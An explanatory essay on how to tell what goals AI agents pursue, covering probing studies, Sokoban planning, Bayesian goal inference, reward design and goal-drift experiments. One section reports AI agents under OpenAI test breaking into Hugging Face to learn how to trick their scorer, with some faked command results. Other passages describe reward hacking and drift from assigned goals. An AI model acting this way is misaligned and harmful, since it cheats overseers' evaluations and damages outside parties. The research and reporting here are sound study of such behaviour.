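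The researchers also checked whether the models did worse because the larger tasks involved more text. They led the Gemini models through the same task one step at a time, without clearing the earlier conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the task themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did worse. The length of the text therefore probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall. But the test doesn't rule out difficulty combining skills, because the researchers decided what the models should do next and when to move on.

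A model that doesn't realise one measurement is too few lacks a skill. The run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure again is better evidence of a skill it wasn't using. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, its towers stayed well below the height predicted from its skills.

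A model may also be pursuing another goal at the same time. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A low score would then show that building the tower conflicted with another goal, much as a person's goals conflict with saving energy.

A high score can also be misleading, because a model that is careless in the separate test will seem less skilled than it is. If it measures each block only once in both the separate test and the larger task, its towers will match the prediction and it will score about 1. The method assumes that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones.

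The method suits targets that nobody has seen an agent reach, because it predicts success on the whole task from performance on the parts. The delivery robot's engineers could test how reliably it enters the lift, presses buttons and finds desks, then work out how often it should reach the sixth floor. If the target is impossible, the best policy does no better than a random one, so the formula divides by zero. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is 0 in that case.

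Psychologists sometimes measure persistence by timing how long people keep trying to form a word from a set of letters, even when the letters don't make one. In a similar test, Everitt and colleagues made a tower of blocks fall partway through the task and checked whether the model rebuilt it. Except for the Gemini models, models that rebuilt more had also scored higher on the main tasks. But persistence can be misleading, because weaker language models sometimes get stuck repeating a command. A long series of measurements may therefore mean that the model is stuck.

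### Mistakes that fit a mistaken map

A model can use all its skills and still fail because it is wrong about its situation. Arghal and colleagues looked for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Each prompt included the whole grid as text, so the model didn't have to explore or remember anything.

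The model chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A model that had only learned to head right, like the CoinRun agent, would have done worse on the mirrored grids.

Keys did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't always override that association.

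The researchers used *probes* to find out how the model represented the grid. A probe is a small program that learns to predict a fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes its input. Here, the probe predicted what was in each square. It was right about 70% of the time and usually placed the goal near its true position, but it was less reliable about walls.

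Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map. That share ranged from 88.4% on fairly open grids to 37.4% in the densest mazes. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

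This is suggestive, but some of the matches could be accidental. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a move that is wrong on the real grid has a fair chance of being right on any inaccurate map. The model's moves also fit the real grid, at about 87%, slightly better than they fit the decoded map. If the map showed exactly what the model was going by, the moves should fit the map better. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they had reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several possible positions, the moves fit the decoded maps better than the real grid, but allowing more positions makes it easier for any move to fit.

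Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time using activations from just after the model wrote out its reasoning, compared with 41.5% using activations from before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. With the earlier activations, it got all of the next five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Guessing would achieve 0.1%, but routes through a grid often contain straight stretches, so a probe could beat that without finding a plan.

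A decoded plan would be valuable evidence about an outcome that an agent has never reached. The robot's engineers could train a probe to decode its route on trips to the lower floors, where they know what the robot did next, and then use the probe when the robot has a parcel for the sixth floor. If the decoded route continued past the lift to a desk upstairs, they could distinguish a failed delivery from a trip planned only as far as the lift.

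### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

A network can contain information that it never uses. For instance, the robot's network may register the parcel's colour even if the colour has no effect on where the robot goes. To show that a decoded plan guides an agent, a researcher has to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent had no built-in planning procedure or explicit model of the game.

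For each square, the researchers trained probes to predict from which direction the agent would next enter it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. These did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network had apparently computed something that wasn't obvious from the board. Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to marked squares. In one case, the agent's plan first followed an appealing route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one.

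Finally, Bush and colleagues altered these representations inside the network, and the agent formed and carried out the plans they had chosen. If the representations had only been forecasts of the agent's moves, altering them would have made the forecasts wrong without changing the moves.

Arghal and colleagues had less success with their language model. They replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different position. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing everything the network has computed about the grid is similar to showing it another grid. They acknowledge that they have not established whether the map they decoded guides the model's moves.

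The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes a clearer failure. It studied an agent that plays Craftax, a game of gathering resources and fighting monsters. Probes trained on the agent's activations predicted its apparent goals accurately, but so did probes that saw only the game, because the situation usually makes it clear what to do next. Changing the activations along the directions the first probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

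The experimenter also changed the agent's behaviour by retraining copies of it for single purposes, such as killing cows, and transferring the settings that had changed most into the original. Transferring 1% of the network's settings or fewer was enough to make the original as good at the new task as the retrained copy. On the post's interpretation, this strengthened particular reflexes rather than giving a general planning ability a new target. Changing what an agent pursues therefore shows that it had a represented goal only if the change is to that representation.

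*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent had to reach a goal in a space divided into four rooms. The experimenters gave a patch in one room the same internal representation as the goal. The agent often made a detour into that patch, even on runs where it later reached the real goal. It seems to have been drawn to whatever its network represented as similar to the goal.

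### Reasons in the agent's own words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal both their beliefs and their aims. But a stated aim, like a decoded plan, needs to be tested to see whether it affects what the model does. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should measure the blocks again and then didn't. One way to test this is to edit the written reasoning and see whether the model acts differently.

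Investigators relied heavily on such reasoning after July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and Hugging Face was not part of the test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents had aimed to steal solutions to the test.

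METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research concluded that the roughly 700 agents involved seemed mainly to want to know how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

The evidence included about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. A language model labeled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, allowing several per agent. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

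The agents' situation supports METR's interpretation. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and many were already confident of this. They could also produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, so they had little need to steal the answers. But they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and fail them for cheating.

They were wrong, because OpenAI had not set up such a check. An observer who knew how the scorer worked, but not what the agents believed, would have struggled to explain why they didn't just submit their answers. The agents' written reasoning showed what they believed. By the end of the period METR studied, the agents still hadn't found a general way to trick the scorer, so METR was attributing to them a goal they had not achieved.

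The goal of passing their own test doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ended their runs early or risked failing in order to get information for others, although several of them thought they could no longer pass anyway. Others had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

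The percentages should be treated with caution for several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. The model that did the labelling, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. About 7% of the records contained faked command results, though METR found only small tests of this kind, and the agents showed no sign of trying to doctor their reasoning. The runs were also very long, and an agent's goal can drift over a long run, so an agent may have joined for one reason and continued for another.

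METR could not run the most useful kind of test because OpenAI had restricted access to the main model after the incident. Someone with access could give similar agents impossible tasks in a sealed environment and truthfully tell half of them that nothing checks how they get their answers. If that half stopped investigating the scorer while the others continued, that would be much better evidence for METR's explanation than a count of the reasons agents wrote down.

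## Agents that act over many steps

Suppose the robot has a parcel for the sixth floor but its battery is nearly empty. It turns away from the lift and drives to a charging dock. An engineer who watches only this drive may think the robot has given up on the delivery. If she sees it leave the dock an hour later and return to the lift with the parcel, she will probably say that it charged in order to deliver.

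Definitions of goals and intentions are easiest to state for a *single-step decider*, an agent that makes one decision and then has no further influence on the outcome. Someone who fires a single bullet is close to being one. Each direction he could aim in has some chance of hitting the target, so an observer can ask whether he picked a good one. The robot's options in the lobby are different because the chance that charging leads to a delivery depends on what the robot does afterward.

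Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of delivering the parcel if it sets out on its low battery, and the usual 4.5% if it sets out with a full one. Let q be the probability that it sets out at all after charging, instead of staying on the dock. Then

P(delivery | go now) = 0.01

P(delivery | charge) = 0.045 × q.

Charging is the better step if q is above 2/9, or about 22%, and the worse step if q is below that. To tell whether charging helps the delivery, an observer therefore has to know something about the robot's later behaviour, which a single action does not show.

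Charging also serves many targets. A full battery helps with deliveries to every floor, and a robot that sought a full battery for its own sake would drive to the dock too. The drive is about equally likely under each of these targets, so observing it barely changes the odds between them. Ward and colleagues' test has the same problem if the engineers apply it only to this action. If they guaranteed the delivery to the sixth floor, the robot might still charge because it needs the power for its next ten parcels.

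### Interrupted halfway

Suppose a cleaner switches the robot off while it is charging. What the robot was pursuing depends partly on whether we attribute goals to single actions, plans or whole policies.

| What has the goal | What an observer must find out | What the robot was pursuing when the cleaner switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| One action | What the drive to the dock achieves by itself | A full battery |
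| A plan | Which further steps the robot had already worked out | The sixth floor, if its plan went that far |
| A whole policy | What the robot would have done next, in a range of circumstances | The sixth floor, if it would have gone back to the lift and kept trying |

Attributing goals to single actions leaves out too much. It implies that someone who bought flour for a cake but broke a leg before baking it was pursuing only the flour. Attributing goals to plans fits how people talk about such cases, but many agents plan only part of the way and work out the rest later. The robot may have planned only as far as the dock and still have been certain to return to the lift. A policy covers those later steps even if nothing in the robot represents them yet. But to use the policy, the engineers need to know what the robot would have done, and they can no longer watch it.

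A comment on *Focus* describes two agents that would be very hard to tell apart after an interruption. They move along a row of places, and at each place they can go forward or return to the start. Training rewarded one agent for reaching a certain place and the other for reaching the next one. Their policies need to differ at only one point in the row, so the difference shrinks toward zero as a share of the policy as the row gets longer. If both agents are interrupted before that point, they will have done the same things while pursuing different targets.

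An agent's plan can also differ from what its policy leads it to do. On the dock, the robot might plan to charge and then go to the sixth floor. But if it makes a new plan whenever its battery is full, and usually chooses an easier parcel, it will rarely go there.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have long discussed a human version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original example to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978. In the version that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He has the time and is the best person for the job, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. Nothing prevents him from doing so, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and the book would go without a review, which is the worst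 outcome. If he declines, somebody else will write a review that isn't as good.

*Actualists* think whether he ought to accept depends on what he would do afterwards, so he ought to decline. *Possibilists* think it depends on what he could do. Accepting is part of the best series of actions open to him, so he ought to accept.

Both answers have a problem. The possibilist recommends a step that will in fact lead to the worst outcome, while the actualist excuses the professor from a task because of his own laziness. Actualism also seems to require the impossible, since it implies that he ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and then write, which is the best thing he can do overall. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply that he can still do everything he ought to. If he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he would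 fail to write after accepting, so the reason for declining would no longer apply.

The two philosophers distinguish between evaluating a set of options and choosing which options belong in it. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they add that the right set depends on the question one wants to answer. Achievability is the best chance that any allowed policy gives, and which policies to allow also depends on the question. If we allow every policy the robot could follow, the achievability of the delivery is 0.045, because the robot could charge and then set out. But suppose the robot would set out after charging only one time in ten, and we hold this habit fixed. Charging then gives a chance of 0.0045 and going now gives 0.01, so the achievability is 0.01 and the better first step is to skip charging.

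The clerk waiting upstairs should rely on figures that take the habit into account. The engineers also need the 0.045 to see how much they could gain by fixing the habit. To know whether the robot *can* make the delivery, they have to ask why it would not follow through. The encyclopedia notes that the debate concentrates on flaws of character, but that an agent might also fail to take a later step because it is ignorant, clumsy or unable to understand it. A robot that stays on the dock only because nobody reminds it about the parcel resembles the professor, and it is reasonable to say that it can deliver. If no reminder or instruction would get it to leave, the problem is more like a missing skill.

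Whether the robot is charging *for the sake of* the delivery depends on whether it expects to set out afterwards. If it does, charging makes sense as a step towards the sixth floor, even if the expectation is wrong. If it correctly expects to set out only one time in ten, it would do better to go now, so the delivery can't explain why it charges. Similarly, a professor who accepts a review in good faith may be pursuing it when he accepts, but one who knows he will never write it is more likely to be seeking the editor's goodwill.

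The debate usually assumes there is a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* defends a third position, based on the idea that the future is open. If nothing yet settles what he would do after accepting, an observer can only give a probability, like the q in the robot's case.

### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

People can often tell what someone is trying to do even when the plan goes wrong. Even eighteen-month-old infants will help an adult they have just watched fail. Many computer methods for recognising plans can't do this, because they assume that the agent will reach its goal. If an agent makes an irreversible mistake, these methods can't match its actions to any goal it might have had.

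Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, instead assume that the agent plans with limited effort. It searches for a route to its goal g, but examines only a limited number of states before it acts. This search budget varies at random. Among the states it could examine next, it prefers those that seem to lie on a cheap route:

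P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g)/γ),

where f is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ controls how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts a *partial plan* that leads to a promising state. It carries this out, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The observer's program works backwards from the agent's actions to its goal:

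P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × Σ P(actions | p) P(p | g),

where the sum is over the plans p that the agent might have made. There are too many to list, so the program keeps a sample of goals paired with partial plans. As it sees more of the agent's actions, it extends the plans and gives more weight to the pairs that fit.

In one example, an agent is in a maze with a red, a yellow and a blue gem. Some of the gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, and uses the key on the first door on the way to the blue gem. The agent should have collected two other keys first, and now it cannot get the blue gem.

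The program does not favor any of the three gems when the agent picks up the key. It rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the red gem's door, and correctly identifies the blue gem as the goal when the agent opens the wrong door. An observer who assumed perfect planning would have ruled out the blue gem at that point, because a perfect planner who wanted it would not have wasted the key. Once the key is gone, no policy can get the agent the blue gem, so the best evidence of pursuit is what the agent did earlier.

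Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program's guesses with those of eight people who watched ten runs, six of which contained detours or failures. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that treats an agent's mistakes as random slips. In one run, the agent seemed to be heading for the yellow gem, then turned back for a second key. The people and the program changed their guesses to the blue gem, while the standard method still favoured the yellow one because it treated turning back as another slip.

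In these mazes, the program's first choice of goal was correct in 74% of runs, even when it had seen only the first quarter of the agent's actions. However, the imperfect runs in that test came from the same planning model that the program assumes. A better test used runs by five people, and the program was right 79% of the time after seeing three quarters of each run. The program always chose from a short list of possible goals, with 3 in the mazes and at most 20 in the other tasks, so it could not have found a goal that was not on the list.

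One of the researchers points out in a comment on *Focus* that this model separates competence from effort. An agent may be good at judging which states are promising but stop searching too soon, or it may judge badly but succeed by searching for a long time. An observer who can estimate both has a better chance of telling an agent that plans badly from one that hardly tried.

### Trying again

An agent that can repeat its attempts may be likely to reach a target that any one attempt would probably miss. If each shot has a 5% chance of hitting and the shots are independent, the chance of at least one hit in twenty is

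1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Even a poor marksman is more likely than not to hit the target if he has twenty shots. Whether the target is achievable for him depends on how many shots he has and whether he would take them.

Suppose that after each miss he fires again with a probability of only 0.8. His overall chance of a hit is then

0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 0.21,

even if he has unlimited ammunition. If he would fire all twenty shots, he would be about three times as likely to succeed, although he shoots no better. Actualists and possibilists would therefore disagree about this case too.

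The shots may also all miss for the same reason. Suppose that on one day in twenty the air is still and every shot hits, while on the other days the wind makes every shot miss. The first shot still has a 5% chance of hitting, but taking twenty shots on the same day doesn't raise the chance of getting a hit. In the gem maze, the agent can't make a second attempt, because it has used up the key.

A marksman who fires once, misses and leaves may never have cared about hitting the target, or he may have wrongly believed he had hit it.

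### When success is certain

For some targets, nobody can confirm success until the time is up. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a goal's *certificate time* as the first step at which everything that has happened so far guarantees that the goal will be met:

τ_g(ξ) = the smallest t such that every continuation of ξ₀, …, ξ_t meets g.

Here ξ is the full course of events and ξ₀, …, ξ_t is the part up to step t. For the goal "reach the room", the certificate time is the moment the agent first enters, because nothing it does later can change that. For "never enter the room", the certificate time is the end of the period, because the agent could still enter at the last step.

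An agent that is supposed to stay out of a server room has failed as soon as it enters, while one that is supposed to get in has not definitely failed until time runs out. If the goal is to stay out forever, no finite log could prove success. A robot that has stayed out for a hundred days has met the goal so far, but a robot with a 1% chance of entering each day would also stay out that long about 37% of the time.

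Switching a robot off also has opposite effects on the two goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat a run that ends early as though its last state were repeated until the end. A robot that breaks down in the corridor therefore fails to reach the room but succeeds in never entering it. This rule makes sense for judging outcomes, but a broken robot is not pursuing anything, so its success is no evidence of what it was trying to do.

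The definition also affects how capable an agent seems if later successes count for less. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' measure multiplies a success by γ raised to the certificate time. With γ = 0.99 and a period of 100 steps, an agent certain to reach the room at step 10 scores about 0.90, while an agent certain to stay out for the whole period scores about 0.37 because its certificate time is step 100. Setting γ to 1 removes the difference.

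### What a goal can express

"Never enter the room" is a condition on a whole course of events, so an observer won't find this goal by looking for a single state that the agent is trying to reach. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to specify a goal is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest state. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) discuss which goals such rewards can express. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between the form of a goal and its meaning. The form might be a list of rewards, and the meaning is the ranking of policies that those rewards produce.

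Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for any finite Markov environment, there is a way to divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward expresses a division if every acceptable policy earns more reward than every unacceptable one.

A small example shows how this can happen. The robot drives along corridor A and then corridor B, and in each it can keep left or right. The building manager doesn't mind which side it uses as long as it is the same in both. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for keeping left and right in A, and b_L and b_R the rewards in B. The two acceptable policies earn a_L + b_L and a_R + b_R, and the two unacceptable ones earn a_L + b_R and a_R + b_L. But

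(a_L + b_L) + (a_R + b_R) = (a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L).

The two pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the state in corridor B records which side the robot used in A. Another solution is to use a language that can express more than Markov rewards. Abel and Ho list *temporal logic*, which can state conditions about order and time, as one such language. An engineer who tries to explain the robot's driving with a reward for its position alone might conclude that it has no goal, even though it is following a simple rule.

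Goals with different forms can also have the same meaning. Abel and Ho give the example of eating out less and cooking at home more, which are nearly the same goal, though the second is easier to plan for. The form of a goal matters for intermediate goals such as charging. To encourage the robot to charge before long trips, the engineers might give it extra points whenever its battery gains charge. If they don't subtract points when it loses charge, the robot can earn unlimited points by repeatedly draining and recharging the battery.

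Extra rewards are sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they have a particular form. Ignoring discounting, if Φ is the battery's charge, the extra reward for each step should be

Φ(after) − Φ(before).

The robot then loses as many points by draining the battery as it gains by filling it, so repeatedly draining and recharging earns nothing. But a robot that always chooses the best action will behave the same with these extra rewards as without them. An observer could not tell from its behaviour whether it represents charging as something worth having or works out each time that a delivery requires it.

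An agent can combine goals even when it can't combine the behaviours that serve them. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a large cheese and one of two smaller ones, and detours to one side or the other depending on which small cheese it wants. If it wants all three, it has to plan a route that collects them. Averaging the two detours might send it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. Similarly, a robot that has to charge and deliver a parcel can't do both by driving to a point midway between the dock and the lift. It has to do one after the other, and at most moments it will seem to be pursuing only one.

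### Whether language models keep a goal

All these definitions assume that the agent keeps the same goal throughout the run. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do. Each model managed a simulated fund and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Stocks that were good for one goal were bad for the other.

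In one set of runs, the models received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to switch. The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget that each model invested in stocks that suited its assigned goal, compared with runs without this pressure. A model that invested 80% in those stocks without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. They drifted much less when the instructions stressed that this was their only goal.

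In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 steps as a means to cutting emissions, then switch to cutting emissions directly. All four drifted more after longer periods of pursuing profit, though the differences between them were large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest, showed no drift in its purchases over 240 runs. But it did drift by inaction, scoring 0.72 in the hardest version because it kept many of the high-emission stocks it was supposed to sell.

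Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. Adding a long stretch of meaningless text between the instructions and the switch had little effect on most models, so the models had not simply lost track of a distant instruction. When the researchers emptied the record of the profit-seeking phase but left the same stocks in the fund, drift no longer increased with the length of the phase. This suggests that the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour. A further test, in which the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with nonsense, also suggested imitation, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

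If that explanation is right, steady behaviour can be poor evidence that a model is pursuing a goal. A model that copies its previous trades will appear to pursue its goal for as long as the goal requires the same trades. The switch is more informative because the right action then differs from what the model has been doing.

Newer models resist pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same fund and found that every model tested except the older GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps under pressure. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had each of the other models take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when allowed to reason first, usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1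 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

In a longer version with a switch of goals, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others named the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the wrong ones they already held. Their purchases alone would have shown no drift. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered existing holdings and the same models had recovered fully in other tests. Misunderstanding the instructions may still explain part of it, since in a separate comparison GPT-5-mini drifted only when the instructions did not say explicitly that it had to use the whole budget, including the stocks it held.

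The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to prioritise by medical need. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, and only Qwen3-235B continued to drift noticeably in both versions of that test. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. They also note that models may favour one of the two values from the start, so a departure from the instructions could reflect a goal the model already had. They ran only five simulations per experiment in the emergency room and ten in the fund.

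Agents can also fail on long runs without moving towards any rival goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens (short pieces of text). Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop of confused behaviour, from which it rarely recovers. These collapses are not clearly connected to the model running out of room for its history. A model's behaviour before it collapses may be good evidence that it was pursuing a profit, just as the behaviour of the agent in the maze revealed its goal before it got stuck.

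### Steering back as a kind of wanting

Language models did badly at long projects, such as large and novel feats of engineering, and showed few signs of wanting anything. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that these are more or less the same fact. Unexpected obstacles keep coming up in a long project, and an agent that got sidetracked by each one would rarely finish. An agent that does finish has to keep steering back towards some target. This is all Soares means by wanting, and he makes no claim about feelings. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but he thinks we might start to talk as though it had goals if it emptied out its oranges, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself back in.

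This claim is close to the older idea of persistence. Like that idea, it would exclude agents that never succeed if wanting an outcome meant causing it. The claim is more plausible if wanting an outcome means steering towards it. A robot that finds the lift out of order, tries the goods lift, and returns to the first lift after its repair is steering towards the upper floors even if it never arrives.

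The argument is strongest for tasks whose obstacles nobody could have prepared for. A long but predictable task needs no steering, just as a music box needs none to play its tune. An agent may also finish a long task because something else keeps it on course, such as a program that repeats its instructions at every step. The agent and the program together may then want the outcome in Soares's sense, even though the agent alone would stray from the task.

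The drift experiments give Soares's claim some support, since newer models, which are generally better at long tasks, also kept to their goal better under pressure. But a model can keep to a goal by copying its earlier steps. Soares accepts that wanting comes in degrees. It may also be uneven, since the same model may return to its goal after one kind of disturbance but not another, for example by reliably correcting its new purchases but not its old holdings.

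He also argues that an agent may steer towards a target its developers did not choose, as the CoinRun agent does. An observer therefore has to choose obstacles that reveal which target the agent has. If engineers disconnect the charging dock, a robot whose target is to deliver its parcel and one whose target is a full battery will both look for another socket. The engineers can tell them apart by leaving a working socket and watching what each robot does when its battery is full.
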